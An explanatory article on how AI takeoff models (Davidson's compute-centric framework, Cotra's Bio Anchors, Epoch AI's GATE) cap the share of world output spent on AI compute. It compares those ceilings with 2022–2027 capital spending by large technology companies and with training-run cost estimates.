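# Ceilings on the share of world output spent on AI compute in takeoff models

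## What a spending ceiling does in a model of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. Researchers who model takeoff usually base their forecasts on compute, which means either the computing operations available for training and running AI systems or the chips that perform them. Chips cost money, so projecting compute over ten or twenty years requires an assumption about how much the world can spend on them. Modelers often express that limit as a fraction of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A model's spending-share ceiling is the largest fraction of GWP that can go to AI compute in any year.

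A takeoff model must include a ceiling on AI compute spending at some point, because that spending has grown much faster than the economy and cannot do so forever. Whether the ceiling changes a forecast depends on how fast spending approaches it and on what else is growing in the meantime.

### From takeoff to effective compute

Takeoff speed can be measured by economic growth or by AI capability. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their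 workflows to the AI and could finish adapting them within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of every person now doing those tasks.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could carry AI past a 5% mark, while at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. By his rough arithmetic, AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, though this measure ignores delays in putting AI to work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he estimates that capability would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, but that deployment would take about ten to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks, if the systems do what people intend.

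Takeoff models forecast AI progress from compute because research on scaling laws has found that a neural network's performance improves predictably with the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes fewer operations each year. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research organization Epoch AI, draws on studies in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute accounts for both trends by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed, one operation in 2025 counts as ten in 2020.

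Davidson then assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI that can perform every cognitive task. His best guess is 10^36 operations, compared with 10^32 for AI that can perform 20% of them. Takeoff lasts about as long as the largest training run takes to grow by the four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, between these two figures. His evidence for the size of the gap includes comparisons between successive language models and between human and chimpanzee brains. This evidence is thin, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The method also leaves out data, which both Davidson and Epoch AI list as a limitation. If good training data ran short, a forecast based on compute alone would be too early.

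### Four factors whose growth rates add

The effective compute in the largest training run is a product:

effective compute in the largest run = dollars spent on compute worldwide × fraction of world compute used in that run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

When growth rates are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every instant, the growth rate of the product above is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the rate of change of each logarithm is that factor's continuous growth rate. A quantity growing at a continuous rate *g* is *e*^(*gt*) times its starting size after *t* years, so a rate of 22% raises it by about 25% in a year, and a rate of 40% raises it by about 49%.

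In a worked example from Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, dollars spent on the largest run grow at 30%, operations per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Effective compute therefore grows at 110%, which triples it every year and multiplies it by a million in a little under 13 years. The rates can be added because they are continuous. The equivalent annual increases are 35%, 49% and 49%, which sum to 133%, although effective compute rises by 200% a year. Dividing 0.69 by a continuous rate gives the doubling time in years, so 28% means doubling every two and a half years. Dividing the rate by 2.3 gives orders of magnitude per year, so 110% is nearly half an order of magnitude.

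Davidson expects that once the world recognizes how valuable AI is, chip production will limit compute more than willingness to pay will. He therefore treats dollars roughly as a count of chips, and operations per dollar as operations per chip. This leaves out the rise in chip prices that a surge in demand would cause. If prices doubled, spending could reach a ceiling with half as many chips.

### Why the money term has to stop

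Algorithmic efficiency appears to have much room to improve. Epoch AI's *GATE* sets its default limit at 10,000 times the level at the start of 2025, with a range from 50 times to 100 million times, and describes the figure as highly speculative. *GATE* also sets a physical limit on total computing of 2 × 10^38 operations a year, because chips give off heat that the Earth must shed. That is about nine orders of magnitude above the estimates it quotes for the world's present stock of computing.

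The share of world output spent on AI compute cannot exceed 100%. If it starts at 1%, it can rise at most a hundredfold, which would leave no output for food or anything else. Those two orders of magnitude would cover half of Davidson's best-guess gap, and a more realistic maximum would cover less. The fraction of world compute used in the largest training run also cannot exceed 100%, and Davidson puts its realistic maximum at about 10%.

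Once the share of gross world product spent on AI compute and the fraction of that compute used in the largest run have both stopped rising, spending on that run can grow only as fast as the world economy, about 3% a year in normal times. In the central projection of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, the forerunner of Davidson's model, spending on the largest run, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at about 28% a year, for a total of 84%. If spending growth slows to 3%, the total falls to 59%. Davidson calculates that a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years to cross at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

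A ceiling slows the growth of effective compute but doesn't stop it. The limit in dollars changes with gross world product. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* says Davidson's simulation has three production functions at its core, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their results determine how much capital, compute and automation are available in the next time step. When AI automates part of the economy, output grows faster. If output growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending at a constant share of output also grows at 7% instead of 3%.

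Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. These are continuous growth rates of about 161% and 125%, so rising spending would account for more than three quarters of the growth in physical training compute. The cost of a single run isn't enough to determine how much of the rise in spending came from a larger world budget and how much from concentrating chips in fewer hands, but both sources are limited.

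### The ceiling and the speed of approach

A model with a ceiling needs another parameter, the share growth rate, which is the growth rate of compute spending minus the growth rate of output. If spending grows at 22% and output at 3%, the share grows at 19%. The ceiling determines where the rise ends; the share growth rate determines how long it takes. The time to reach the ceiling is

ln(ceiling ÷ starting share) ÷ share growth rate

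If the share of world output spent on AI compute starts at 1% and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, it reaches a ceiling of 10% after eleven and a half years. If the forecast event, for example full automation of cognitive work, comes in year 8, the share is then about 5%, and tripling the ceiling to 30% would not change the date. Raising the share's growth rate from 20% to 25% would increase spending in year 8 by about half, and the event would come sooner. If the event instead comes in year 20, spending has already reached the ceiling, so the forecast date depends on where the ceiling is set. Tripling the ceiling would then triple the money available in that year.

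Even when spending reaches the ceiling, the ceiling affects dates only through its logarithm. Doubling it adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to effective compute, which is small compared with a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson's ceiling of 10% of gross world product seldom binds, because in his simulations AI can usually do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

### Annual spending and the stock of chips

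A limit on what the world spends in a year is a limit on new chips. AI runs on all the chips in working order, including those bought in earlier years. In *GATE*, the stock of physical compute *Q* changes according to

d*Q*/d*t* = *I* × *H* − *δQ*

where *I* is yearly investment in chips after the extra costs of rapid expansion, *H* is operations per dollar and *δ* is the rate at which chips drop out of use. Epoch AI sets *δ* at 30% a year, a figure based on the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

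In a hypothetical case where spending levels off, chip purchases grow by 50% a year until they reach $160 billion in year 0, then stay there. Each year 30% of the existing stock goes out of use, and chip performance and prices stay constant.

| Year | Chips bought ($ billion) | Chips retired ($ billion) | Stock at year's end ($ billion) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 60 | 300 | 50% |
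| 1 | 160 | 90 | 370 | 23% |
| 2 | 160 | 111 | 419 | 13% |
| 3 | 160 | 126 | 453 | 8% |
| 4 | 160 | 136 | 477 | 5% |
| 5 | 160 | 143 | 494 | 4% |

Spending stops growing as soon as it reaches the ceiling, but the stock of chips is 65% larger five years later. The stock levels off near $533 billion, where retirements equal purchases. If hardware keeps improving, total computing power continues to grow even then, because faster chips replace the retired ones. Better algorithms take effect sooner than better hardware because they raise the effective compute of every installed chip, while hardware improvements affect only new purchases.

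The stock also lags when spending accelerates, and Davidson reports that including this delay makes takeoff slightly slower in his model. The stock and purchases can grow at different rates in practice too. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. The stock would be expected to grow faster than purchases if purchases had previously been growing even faster.

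When a company's stock of chips grows more slowly, the company can further delay the effect on its largest training run by moving chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this would allow one or two more years of fivefold growth. A slowdown in spending may therefore take several years to affect the size of the largest training run, which these models use to estimate AI's abilities.

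### Three treatments of the share

Davidson uses a fixed ceiling on the world's total spending on compute, while Cotra uses one on the cost of a single training run. Fixed ceilings are appealing because they are transparent. A reader who thinks 10% of GWP is too high can enter another number and rerun the model.

Other forecasters set a path for compute in advance. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in April 2025, world AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so the company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year through December 2027. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, growth in world compute slows from a historical 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of bottlenecks in the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI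 Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take OpenAI's compute projection as given and work out what it implies for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In their model that length grows in proportion to compute growth, so slower compute growth delays milestones. None of these paths needs an explicit ceiling, but each implies some share of GWP, and that share needs more checking the further the path runs. For example, growth of 2.25-fold a year is unremarkable over three years but would multiply world compute more than 3,000 times over ten.

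In *GATE*, the share of output spent on compute is a result of the model. An imaginary planner divides output each year between consumption and several kinds of investment, including compute, to maximize the present value of consumption over time. The planner spends more on chips when the expected returns justify it, but the steeply rising costs of rapid expansion slow the pace. Davidson concedes that his model has no such mechanism, calling its assumptions about how investment changes "hacky" and listing the absence of investors' incentives among its limitations. However, the planner's choices in *GATE* are only as good as the assumed returns. In the basic version, the planner foresees these returns perfectly, which no actual investor in data centers can do.

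## How much of world output goes to AI compute now

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, or roughly 0.57% of gross world product. This only approximates the share a takeoff model needs, because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers and excludes every other company's spending. Counting only AI chips probably gives a share below 0.2%, while adding one more large company to the four raises the 0.57% figure above 0.6%.

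If the share grows at 20% a year, a starting point one third as high adds five and a half years to the time it takes to reach any given ceiling.

### What the largest companies spend

Capital expenditure (capex) is the easiest measure to follow because listed companies report it every quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion for the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' full-year forecasts have risen by about $90 billion since January.

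| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026, made in October ($ billion) | Spent January–September ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 175.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132.0 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | 106.0 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83.1 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–740 | 496.7 |

The last column comes from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report on the companies' accounts. Fitzgerald's total for the same nine months is about $18 billion higher, probably because he includes finance leases, under which a company takes over equipment at once and pays for it in installments. The gap is under 4%, so a modeler can use either basis as long as it is the same every year.

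The forecasts imply fourth-quarter spending of $205–225 billion on Fitzgerald's figures, close to the third quarter's level, but the implied changes differ by company. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's purchases reached $75.8 billion in the third quarter, yet the company would have only $44 billion left to spend in the fourth. Alphabet's spending would have to rise from $51 billion to at least $63 billion, and Meta's from $35 billion to about $50 billion. The year's total could easily fall outside the forecast range, but an error of $30 billion would change the share of GWP by only 0.02 percentage points.

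On roughly the same basis, the four companies' capex was about $155 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, about $250 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the companies' accounts and include leases. The 2024 figure is derived from Fitzgerald, who notes that spending in the third quarter of 2026 equaled 84% of capex in all of 2024. The growth rates below are continuously compounded.

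| Year | Capex of the four ($ billion) | GWP ($ trillion) | Share of GWP | Share of US GDP | Growth of capex | Growth of share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 102.7 | 0.15% | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2023 | 155 | 107.2 | 0.14% | 0.6% | 0% | −4% |
| 2024 | 250 | 111.6 | 0.22% | 0.9% | 48% | 44% |
| 2025 | 410 | 118.2 | 0.35% | 1.3% | 49% | 44% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 730 | 128 | 0.57% | 2.2% | 58% | 50% |

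For 2026, $730 billion of capex divided by $128 trillion of world output is 0.57%. Slightly older figures, $725 billion of planned capex and a round $120 trillion of output, give 0.6%.

The share has nearly quadrupled in three years, growing by an average of 46% a year from 2023 to 2026. Measured from 2022, the average is only 33%, because capex was flat in 2023 while the world economy kept growing. Any extrapolation of the trend therefore depends on whether it starts from 2022 or 2023.

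### World output, US output and the choice of prices

The GWP figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. World Bank estimates, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, differ by less than 0.2% in each year. The 2026 figure is still a forecast and has been rising. It was $123.6 trillion in the October edition of the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025), $126.3 trillion in the April 2026 edition, and above $128 trillion in the October 2026 forecasts, which Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reproduces. The 2026 share is between 0.57% and 0.59% under all three forecasts, so this uncertainty is far smaller than the uncertainty about spending on AI compute.

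These figures convert each country's output to dollars at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes a total at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. By that measure, the 2026 world economy is worth $222.8 trillion and the share falls to 0.33%. Market exchange rates are better here because buyers of advanced chips pay international prices wherever they are. Purchasing power parity might be more sensible for land and construction labor, but those are a smaller part of the cost.

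Inflation is a more likely source of mistakes. The table's output figures are in current dollars, so they rise when prices rise or the dollar weakens. They show GWP growing by about 8% in 2026, although the IMF expects real growth of only 3.1%. Capex is in current dollars too, so the share is unaffected. But when calculating how fast the share grows, the growth rates of capex and GWP must both include inflation or both exclude it. A modeler who subtracts 3% real growth from the 58% growth of capex gets a growth rate of 55% for the share, when the right answer is 50%.

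The same spending is 2.2% of US GDP, four times its share of world output, using the October forecast of $32.64 trillion for the United States. The US share is convenient for comparisons with national investment booms such as railways, but it doesn't measure what the US economy devotes to AI, because the four companies also build data centers abroad and import much of the equipment for their American ones. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes an IMF forecast in which these large imports offset the boost that AI investment gives to US growth. South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand receive part of the benefit by supplying hardware. Dividing by world output avoids the problem because one country's imports are another's exports.

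### What the capex of four companies includes and omits

Amazon is the main source of spending unrelated to AI. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, or 65%. The growth rates Fitzgerald gives imply a share of about 79% in the second quarter. If AWS's share is 70% for the full year, about $65 billion of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other non-cloud uses. Subtracting that leaves about $665 billion for the four companies, or 0.52% of GWP.

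Even that isn't all AI, because cloud data centers still run databases, websites and email, and the companies don't publish a split. Amazon argues that AI customers also buy more ordinary storage and computing, which makes the two harder to separate. The non-AI portion was surely larger in the past. Fitzgerald puts the ten-year trend for AWS's share of Amazon's capex at 44%, well below the current level. So the $155 billion of capex in 2022 included much less AI spending than its size suggests, and AI spending has grown faster than total capex.

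Leaving out other companies biases the estimate downward. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centers in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Adding all of it to the four companies' total gives $818 billion, or 0.64% of GWP, though some of it presumably pays for rockets and satellites. The estimate also omits specialist cloud providers, governments and the large Chinese technology companies. Each $100 billion they spend on AI compute would add about 0.08 percentage points.

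The four companies also use capacity that never appears in their own capex. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding the remaining $33 billion or so. Alphabet rents computing capacity from other cloud companies, as The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports. The owners of that capacity bear the capital cost. Alphabet also sells its own AI chips. It records the parts it buys for those sales as inventory, so they count as capex only when a customer installs them.

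Filling such gaps by adding other companies' figures can count the same chips several times. Suppose a chip designer sells $10 billion of processors to a cloud company. The cloud company installs them in new data centers at a total cost of $16 billion, including the processors, and an AI developer pays $5 billion a year to use them. The world has spent $16 billion on new computing capacity, but adding the chip designer's revenue, the cloud company's capex and the developer's rental bill gives $31 billion. Counting spending at only one point in this chain avoids the problem. Capex works well if it covers every owner of data centers, whether or not the owner uses them.

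### From data centers to chips

Davidson's model started from 2022 figures of about $20 billion a year for AI chips and $550 billion for all semiconductors, or 0.02% and 0.54% of a GWP of $102.7 trillion. The four companies' 2026 capex is larger than world spending on semiconductors in 2022, both in dollars and as a share of output. The comparison is inexact because capex also covers concrete, cooling equipment and power connections.

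In the third quarter, Alphabet put 65% of its technical infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. If the other companies split their spending the same way, the $665 billion left after removing Amazon's non-cloud spending includes about $430 billion for servers and networking, or 0.34% of GWP. Servers also contain memory, storage and ordinary processors, and some have no AI chips. If AI chips make up half of the $430 billion, the four companies are spending about $215 billion on them, or 0.17% of GWP. The one-half share is an assumption, so this estimate is rough. Spending by other buyers would raise the total.

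Even so, AI chip spending would be almost eleven times Davidson's 2022 figure, a continuous growth rate of 59% a year in dollars and 54% as a share of output. The dollar rate is faster than the 33% average for total capex over the same four years, as one would expect if the companies shifted their budgets toward AI while increasing them. A higher proportion of AI chips would make the growth faster still.

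In 2022, AI chips made up under 4% of the semiconductor market on Davidson's figures, so their makers could expand a long way by taking over factory capacity from other products. Spending of $215 billion equals 39% of the 2022 market. That figure overstates AI chips' share of factory capacity, because the industry has grown since 2022 and high profit margins raise the chips' price relative to the capacity they use. Still, AI chips now have much less room to grow by displacing other chips.

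### The yearly cost of using compute

Capex counts the full price of a chip in the year it is bought, although the chip will run for several years. An alternative measure is the cost of using all installed chips for a year, which is roughly what customers would pay in total to rent them for that year. This is the natural figure to compare with a year of AI revenue.

Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to forty. If 65% of the four companies' capex since 2022 went to assets that last six years and the rest to assets that last twenty, depreciation in 2026 comes to about $168 billion, counting only half of 2026's purchases because they arrive over the course of the year. A 10% return on the remaining value adds about $107 billion, for a total of $275 billion, or 0.21% of GWP, excluding electricity and staff.

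The yearly cost is therefore well under half of capex, because most of the equipment is new and its buyers will spread the cost over years to come. Shorter equipment lives would not close the gap. If everything lost value at 30% a year, the rate at which chips drop out of use in Epoch AI's *GATE*, the yearly cost would rise only to around $350 billion, because faster losses also leave a smaller stock on which to earn a return. If purchases stopped growing, the yearly cost would rise until it exceeded them by the amount of the return.

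| What is counted in 2026 | $ billion | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies plus SpaceX | 818 | 0.64% |
| Capex of the four companies | 730 | 0.57% |
| The same, without Amazon's non-cloud spending | 665 | 0.52% |
| Servers and networking, at Alphabet's ratio | 430 | 0.34% |
| A year's use of the four companies' assets, without electricity or staff | 275 | 0.21% |
| AI chips, if they are half of servers and networking | 215 | 0.17% |

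Davidson's and Epoch AI's equations take annual purchases as their input, so the yearly cost of use is the wrong figure for them. The starting share should cover the same spending as the ceiling, which means 0.17% for a limit on chip spending and closer to 0.5% or 0.6% for a limit that includes buildings and power. Pairing a chip-only starting share with a limit on everything would overstate the remaining room for growth by a factor of three or more.

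### Plans for 2027

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, but all four have indicated that spending will rise. Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks their combined capex will probably reach a trillion dollars unless there is a deliberate slowdown in the AI industry. A Bank of America estimate reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) goes as high as $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies.

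If GWP grows by 4.4% in 2027, as the IMF's April projections imply, it will reach about $134 trillion. Spending of $1 trillion would then be 0.75% of world output, and the Bank of America figure would be 0.87%. At $1 trillion, the share would grow by about 27%, down from 50% in 2026. At the Bank of America figure, it would grow by about 42%. Spending of $1 trillion would set a record in dollars, but the share of world output, which is the variable takeoff models use, would grow much more slowly than in 2026.

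That conclusion depends on which companies are counted. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its 2026 figure. Including it in both years brings the 2027 share to about 0.96% and raises the share's growth from 27% to 40%, still assuming the other four companies spend a trillion dollars. As spending spreads to more companies, a fixed list of four will increasingly understate the trend.

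The money for further growth in capital spending may not arrive. Growth beyond the 2026 level will depend much more on lenders and shareholders than growth up to it did. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144 billion more cash than they spent on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was only $1.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion on buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, but they have since stopped, so they can't free up more cash that way. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds between January and September, and Goldman Sachs expects a further $400 billion of borrowing in 2027, LaC News24 reports.

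Alphabet, at least, has already committed much of the money. At the end of September it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. These commitments run over several years and cover energy as well as hardware, so they can't all be counted in a single year's share, but they make it harder to cut spending sharply in 2027. Spending could still fall below plan if deliveries are late. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity had fallen behind.

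## The ceiling on a single training run in Cotra's Bio Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), caps the cost of a single training run. Cotra estimates how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. She bases the estimate on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. She then forecasts when one organization could afford that much compute.

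Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's best-guess settings. Spending on the largest run starts at $1 billion in 2025 (in 2020 dollars, or roughly $1.2 billion in 2025 prices), doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows at 3% a year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent relatively little time on this part of the model. She put most of her effort into the compute requirement.

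### Her reasons for the numbers

In 2020 the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. It cost about $1 million, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts. Hadshar quotes the rest of Cotra's reasoning. Cotra guessed that companies had unpublished runs two to eight times as large. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would mean doubling the cost about every six months, which she thought consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She expected several companies to pay for runs costing a few hundred million dollars because the research was promising, before the models earned much. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million.

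For the years up to 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it thought it could train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and she thought one might borrow 10–50% of its market value, or $100–500 billion. This suggested a project budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. With salaries, data and smaller experiments, the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, so she allowed $100 billion for that run.

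If "hundreds of billions" means $200–500 billion, Cotra's ranges allow the final run in 2040 to cost from $20 billion to $250 billion, and the doubling time from 2025 to be from 1.9 to 3.5 years. Her central figures differ slightly. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounds to about two in the text, while the model's best-guess value is 2.5 years. Hadshar reports that Cotra confirmed 2.5 years is a sensible reading of the model from 2025 onward.

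The table shows both versions in billions of 2020 dollars, with a ceiling that starts at about $250 billion in 2025 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Largest run, doubling every 2.5 years | Largest run, doubling every 2 years | 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| 2030 | 4 | 6 | 290 |
| 2035 | 16 | 32 | 336 |
| 2040 | 64 | 181 | 390 |
| 2045 | 256 | 452 (at ceiling) | 452 |
| 2050 | 523 (at ceiling) | 523 (at ceiling) | 523 |

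Spending reaches the ceiling around 2047 at the slower rate and around 2042 at the faster one. The table assumes uninterrupted doubling, but *Transformative AI and Compute* describes Cotra's spending path as a logistic curve, so spending in her model would slow as it approached 1%. At the ceiling, spending grows only as fast as GDP, so at 3% growth the next doubling takes 23 years.

Cotra based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, but those were projects lasting several years, and her ceiling applies to a single training run. Under her ratio of project cost to run cost, a run costing 1% of GDP would belong to a project costing 2–10% of a year's GDP. Over five years, that averages 0.4–2% a year, while both historical programs peaked below 1%. The ceiling therefore fits these precedents if the final run accounts for at least about a quarter of the project's budget.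 If it accounts for only a tenth, the project's average yearly spending would be more than twice the peak of either program as a share of GDP.

### What 1% of US GDP would pay for

The IMF's forecast of $32.64 trillion for US GDP in 2026 puts the ceiling at $326 billion, or 0.25% of gross world product. The ceiling was $233 billion in 2021, which is the threshold that Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* takes from Cotra. Most of the increase is inflation. Cotra's 3% growth rate excludes inflation, so inflation has to be added to it before comparing the ceiling with current spending.

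A budget of $326 billion could rent far more hardware for a four-month training run than it could buy. Cotra priced compute at rental rates, using about $1 an hour for an Nvidia V100 chip. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and their owner needs a 10% return, four months of use costs about 13% of the purchase price, before electricity. At that rate, a four-month run costing $326 billion would use hardware worth $2.4 trillion, more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will have spent on all capex from 2022 through 2026.

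Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* instead estimates how many chips a national project could buy with a given share of GDP. If 1% of US GDP limits chip purchases, the same four-month run would cost only about $43 billion at rental prices. The two readings of "1% of GDP on a training run" differ by a factor of seven and a half, so a modeler who uses Cotra's ceiling should also price compute the way she did.

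### One buyer's budget and the world's

A ceiling on one run is a judgment about how much a single organization could raise and would risk on one model. The present ceiling is about 1.5 times Amazon's entire capex forecast for 2026, the largest of the four companies' forecasts. Lennart Heim, who then led compute governance work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Fortune (2024) that AI's capabilities would "need to be quite good" before anyone spent 1% of GDP on one run. He had earlier warned that the hardware cost of a single frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s.

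World spending on compute is the sum of many training-run budgets, and Cotra's limit applies to each run separately. Ten developers could each train a model at the limit, or one developer could do so several times in a decade.

A takeoff forecast also has to count the many chips that run finished models instead of training new ones. If the largest training run uses 10% of the world's compute, which Davidson considers a realistic maximum, a run at Cotra's ceiling implies that the world is using compute worth about 2.5% of GWP a year. If the run uses only 2% of the world's compute, the total rises to nearly 13% of GWP, which is above Davidson's ceiling of 10% on all compute spending. If total spending were at Davidson's ceiling and the largest run used a tenth of it, that run would use 1% of GWP, four times what Cotra allows.

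### Revisions, rival forecasts and actual costs

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, but she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become "a little less likely" after technology shares fell sharply. Hadshar lists no change to the 1% ceiling.

Cotra changed her estimate of hardware costs much more. The A100, the V100's successor, offered two to three times as much computing per dollar, and large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical capacity, up from a third. Together, these corrections mean that a dollar bought 6 to 13.5 times as much compute as she had assumed. This increases the size of the largest affordable run as much as multiplying its budget by the same factor would.

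Cotra's spending forecast can be compared with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median prediction of its superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) was that the largest AI experiment in 2024 would cost $35 million. Their later figures implied a doubling time of 8.4 years, which gives only about $300 million in 2050. Many of them applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and one team argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million for years. Of the inputs compared, spending growth explained the largest part of the difference between their results and Cotra's.

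The superforecasters' prediction had already proved too low by 2023, when Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date passed $35 million, though that estimate was still less than a tenth of $1 billion. Cotra's near-term predictions were too high. She thought it quite likely that a $20 million run would finish by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. One XPT team estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost $4.6 million. In mid-2022 the highest estimate in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* was $3.27 million, for Google's Minerva. These estimates use different methods and leave out unpublished runs, but they are too far below Cotra's predictions for measurement error to explain the whole gap.

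Developers don't publish the cost of individual training runs, and no confirmed figure exists for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI found that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from $4.6 million for GPT-3, the largest run would cost about $690 million in 2024, $2.4 billion in 2025 and $8.5 billion in 2026. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly expected runs to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. An extrapolation and an executive's expectation are weak evidence of what developers paid. But they suggest that Cotra's forecast for 2026, about $1.6 billion in current prices, probably has the right order of magnitude and may be several times too low.

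Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reaches a similar verdict, calling Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on willingness to spend and crediting them with more or less predicting the boom in data centers. This is somewhat generous to Cotra, who was forecasting the cost of one run, while the boom is in spending on all compute. The article finds a far larger error in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year against the article's figure of 200%. Over five years that difference multiplies effective compute by 65, which is also the ratio of the present ceiling to the cost of a $5 billion run.

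Nobody has tested the ceiling. A run costing $8.5 billion would be 2.6% of it. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would reach the ceiling around 2029, whereas on Cotra's path they reach it in the 2040s. An earlier extrapolation from Minerva, in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, passed $233 billion in 2032, with a range of 2031 to 2036. The paper describes that extrapolation as naive and cost growth as likely to slow.

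### Whether one run is still the right unit

Comparing costs this way assumes that a developer's best model comes from one large run. In 2022, some XPT forecasters doubted that this would remain true. One suggested that developers might shift to modular systems, so that total spending on training would rise while each experiment stayed small. Another expected the models of 2050 to be long-lived and to improve incrementally "rather than in a single massive go".

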